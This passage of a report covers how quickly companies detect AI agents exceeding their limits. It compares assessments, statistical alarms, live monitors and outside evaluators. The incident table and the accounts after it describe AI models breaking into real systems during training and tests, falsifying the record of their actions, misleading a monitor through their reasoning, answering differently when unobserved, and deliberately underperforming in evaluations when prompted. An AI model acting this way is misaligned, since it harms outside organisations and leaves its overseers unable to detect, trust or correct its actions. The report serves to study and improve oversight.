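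The guidelines by Sidhu and colleagues suggest ranking alerts and merging duplicates to avoid overwhelming staff. Software must not suppress severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. People should remain a source of alerts, since Yan and colleagues found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues based the guidelines on standards and earlier research, and did not test whether companies that follow them detect faults sooner.

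### Detection and response must be faster than the harm

A time-to-detection target is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. The condition is

detection delay + response time < time until serious harm.

Suppose the retailer can recover a mistaken refund for five days. The CUSUM alarm takes 1.7 days on average, reading the sessions takes one day, and changing the permissions takes half a day. That adds up to 3.2 days, so the retailer can recover many of the overpayments. A monthly assessment would usually find the problem too late to recover them, however fast the repair. The average is not quite enough here either, because some alarms take much longer than 1.7 days.

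*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same condition to a much larger harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, an imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could help inexperienced people cause large-scale harm if they got around its safeguards. After release, paid testers keep looking for ways around the safeguards, and a risk model turns their findings into an estimate. If the estimate suggests that risk will exceed a set threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

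Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary; it stands for a developer's cautious estimate of the time it will need. To check whether a month would be short enough, they simulated the sudden spread of a technique that defeats every safeguard. In their example, risk passed the threshold after three months, because an inexperienced attacker needs a long time to succeed even with an unrestricted assistant. In the safety case, the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, so detection could take up to two months and still leave a month before risk passed the threshold.

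The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, and Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that one month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within a few days. A company that adopted the one-month figure without estimating how quickly its own harms develop would have no reason to believe it was short enough, and one month would be far too long for the retailer's overpayments.

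Some harms happen within a single session, before counts across sessions can detect them. One defence is a monitor that judges each step and can stop the agent. *E-valuator* (2025) does this with sequential tests. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a calibrated threshold. On mathematical problems, the sequential tests detected more wrong solutions overall, but the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about half the solution. Which monitor is better depends on whether the harm comes at the end or along the way.

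*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports a monitor that typically warns three to four steps before an agent commits a violation. The monitor worked best where violations were almost certain. In the research and communication tasks, all 100 recorded runs ended in a violation, and the researchers could identify states from which one was very likely within five steps. They found no such states in system administration and debugging, where only 3% to 4% of runs ended in a violation. The retailer's agent violates its limits in 0.2% of sessions, so the retailer probably can't count on an early warning either. The payment software has to refuse prohibited refunds that would leave the account within seconds.

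## What can assessments and monitoring together still miss?

The retailer's chart raises an alarm within about two days on average, but it counts only the violations that the software records. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their own agents had taken unauthorised actions. Where the dates are known, the companies took between two hours and about seven months to detect them.

| What happened | Stage | Behaviour | Discovery | Disclosure | What revealed it |
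|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model entered an Australian Medicare portal | Training and evaluation | 18 June | By 12 August | Government 10 September, public 24 September | Search of past runs |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Security testing | From April | 24 July | Organisations from 27 July, public 30 July | Search of past tests |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | Security testing | January | August | Public 9 September | Collecting records for METR |
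| Meta agent exposed user and company data | Internal use | March | After two hours | In the press by 16 July | Unknown |
| OpenAI's long-running model took unwanted actions | Limited internal use | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July | Monitoring during use |

### Eight weeks to discovery, six more to disclosure

The OpenAI model was researching Australia's public spending on medicines when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

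Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The model entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and the government told the public on 24 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the incident, and another 43 days passed before the public knew.

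OpenAI found the incident by searching billions of past runs after a different incident in July, when its models escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes a spokesperson describing the target of the search as "misaligned model activity". The portal's owner had not noticed the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect it.

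Monitoring that covered training runs might have caught the access in June, and OpenAI would have found it sooner if it had run the same search earlier. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the Hugging Face incident made its work on monitoring all stages of training more urgent.

Neither measure would have shortened the remaining 43 days. OpenAI waited about four weeks before it emailed Services Australia, and it used an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later statement, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A retailer likewise needs to decide in advance who will tell a customer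 about a mishandled dispute, and how soon.

### An incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next. In each, a Claude model working on a security exercise had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before the search. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

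Anthropic needed one day to find the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, so a monthly search of the same kind would probably have found the April cases by May. The company says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so even an alarm that came a few hours late might have limited the damage. Checking the network connection before the exercises would have been better still, because Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

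The July search for such incidents missed one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January. The search had left out the set of transcripts that included this incident. Anthropic came across them in August, about seven months after the incident, while collecting material for METR.

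Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about the four when it set up the search.

The company's interpretation of the incidents also changed. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

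Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Newer monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards caught two incidents but missed the one that worries Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning was misleading. Since these tests used known incidents, the results may overstate how well the monitors would detect a kind of behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

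### Two cases from internal use

The shortest known delay was at Meta. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. They don't say what revealed the exposure. A full assessment every few weeks could hardly have shortened that delay. Faster monitoring could have, but people can copy exposed data within minutes, so restricting what the agent could share would have offered more protection.

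The clearest case of monitoring finding what tests had missed is OpenAI's long-running model, to which the company paused internal access. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored internal use revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had not. Running the same tests earlier or more often would not have helped, because they did not cover these failures.

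While access was paused, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents. It reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in later use. The 20 July post came after limited access had returned, so its date doesn't show how long the behaviour went unnoticed.

Three of the five entries in the table come from training or testing, where the models had fewer safeguards than released products. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The cases therefore don't show how often a customer-service agent would exceed its limits, but they are better evidence of how long a company can hold a record of a serious event without anybody reading it.

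The known cases are also only those that somebody found and made public. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' offensive capabilities, suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that went undetected or undisclosed, according to *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News. An average of the known delays would therefore be too low.

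### What outside assessors can cover

A company that missed an event once may miss it again, which is one argument for outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers' offices with access similar to employees'. They could then examine internal systems that they cannot test through a public interface.

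In a March 2026 pilot, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some kinds of agent activity, for example, were not monitored at all. The pilot covered most of Charnock and colleagues' questions about which activity the monitors cover and how accurate they are. It apparently did not examine whether flagged sessions reached a reviewer in time to prevent harm. A reviewer of the retailer's agent would leave a similar gap if they confirmed that the software flags disputed charges but did not check whether anyone reads the flags.

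Coverage figures can hide such gaps. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but its monitoring of models' reasoning did not run on the security tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. For the retailer, 0.1% is one session a day. Missing a random session loses little, but the retailer would miss the sessions that matter most if the unmonitored one always came from the one shop where the agent may refund $1,000.

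In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. They had planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and the AI models they used cost roughly $400,000. If all of that money had gone on the transcripts, each would have cost about $300 to analyse, compared with about $13 to score one of micro1's interviews.

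The investigators still could not see everything. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their actions. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

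An outside assessment can also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their monitoring along with their agents. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after a serious incident or major change. They regard periodic reviews as a temporary substitute. But few organisations are qualified to do this, and their staff might have to give up other work, such as pre-release evaluations.

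Outsiders also depend on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on an internal Anthropic document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 16 October that Anthropic had since promised METR more access.

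METR is also investigating Anthropic's four security incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. An investigation that long can't stop a harmful action in time, but it can correct a company's own account. This one helped even before it began, because Anthropic found the January incident while preparing material for it.

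### The cost of keeping and reading records

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, fetch credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, storing and processing the records becomes impractically expensive. Checking for problems in real time adds to the cost. One set of Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, initially raised the computing cost of running the model by 23%.

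One proposal is to match monitoring to risk. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. The same principle works within a single system. For example, Anthropic cut the extra compute its classifiers need to about 1% by checking in two stages, and its judge for Claude Code also checks in two stages.

Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies may log only one data packet in 1,000. If the retailer kept only one session in 1,000 and its agent mishandled one disputed charge a day, it would record such a case about once every 1,000 days. The retailer would do better to keep the action log for every session and save full conversations only for the risky ones.

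Deleting records can also prevent companies from finding incidents later. OpenAI and Anthropic could search for old incidents only because they had kept the transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted them after 90 days, it would have had no record of the January incident by August.

### Too many alerts

More monitoring produces more alerts, and somebody has to judge them. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of security operations centre professionals report burnout. Judging an agent's work can also take expertise. At the bank, a reviewer may have to decide whether the agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

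AI models can take over much of the first reading. One person working full-time would have needed about 77 years to spend one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged. But an AI reviewer can be misled, as Anthropic's monitors were by the model's reasoning, and automated filters may discard a correct alert before a person sees it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic occasionally updates such filters without evaluating how the change affects the share of real problems caught.

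The retailer can limit this risk by having people review a sample of the discarded alerts too, especially after each change to the filter. Otherwise, a shorter queue could mean that the agent has improved or that the filter has begun to discard real violations.

### Privacy

A customer who disputes a charge may explain why she is short of money, and she can reasonably object to a company storing that explanation for months so that reviewers can look for faults in an agent. To address this, Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies decide from the start what to log, who may see the logs and how long to keep them.

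Another option is to check conversations without storing them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. But such software can flag only what it is already set up to detect. If a new kind of fault is discovered in August, nobody can search January's conversations for it unless the company kept them.

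The retailer could compromise by deleting most conversations after a few weeks and keeping the action log for a year. It could then still look for old overpayments, but it could no longer find most of the old disputes that the agent settled alone.

### Agents that respond to observation

A model may behave differently when it sees signs that somebody is watching, as well as when it recognises a test. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm after being told that no outside observer would see its answers. An agent's own explanation is therefore a weak substitute for an independent record of what it did.

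Anthropic ran into a related difficulty when it recreated the incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% means for real systems, and it calls building tests that represent behaviour in deployment an open research problem.

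Reading the model's reasoning is a partial solution. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which access to reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. But that access caused the miss in the Mythos 5 case, so a company could run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions. Even this may become less effective. Charnock and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its model Astra can, when prompted, deliberately perform badly in evaluations without specialised monitors noticing, though this doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted.

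### Harm spread over many sessions

Some harms can't be seen in any single session. In the Hugging Face incident, agents exchanged messages on a shared board, so a monitor that read only one agent's transcript would have missed part of what they were doing together. The usual remedy is to link related sessions, as the retailer does when it adds up refunds by customer, but this requires somebody to know which link to look for.

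Suppose the retailer's agent gives customers who write poor English $3 less on average than others with the same complaint. Every refund is within the limit, the customers don't know what others received, and a reviewer who reads one of these sessions sees a polite conversation and a plausible amount. The gap appears only when the two groups' average refunds are compared. If individual refunds typically vary by $25 around their average, and 20 of the agent's 200 daily refunds go to these customers, the retailer needs about a month of data for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% significance test.

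An assessment after the first week would probably miss it, and so would a monitor that checks each refund against the $100 limit. A later assessment could find it by comparing groups of customers, but the retailer would have to record or estimate how well each customer writes English. Customers may not want the retailer to keep that information.
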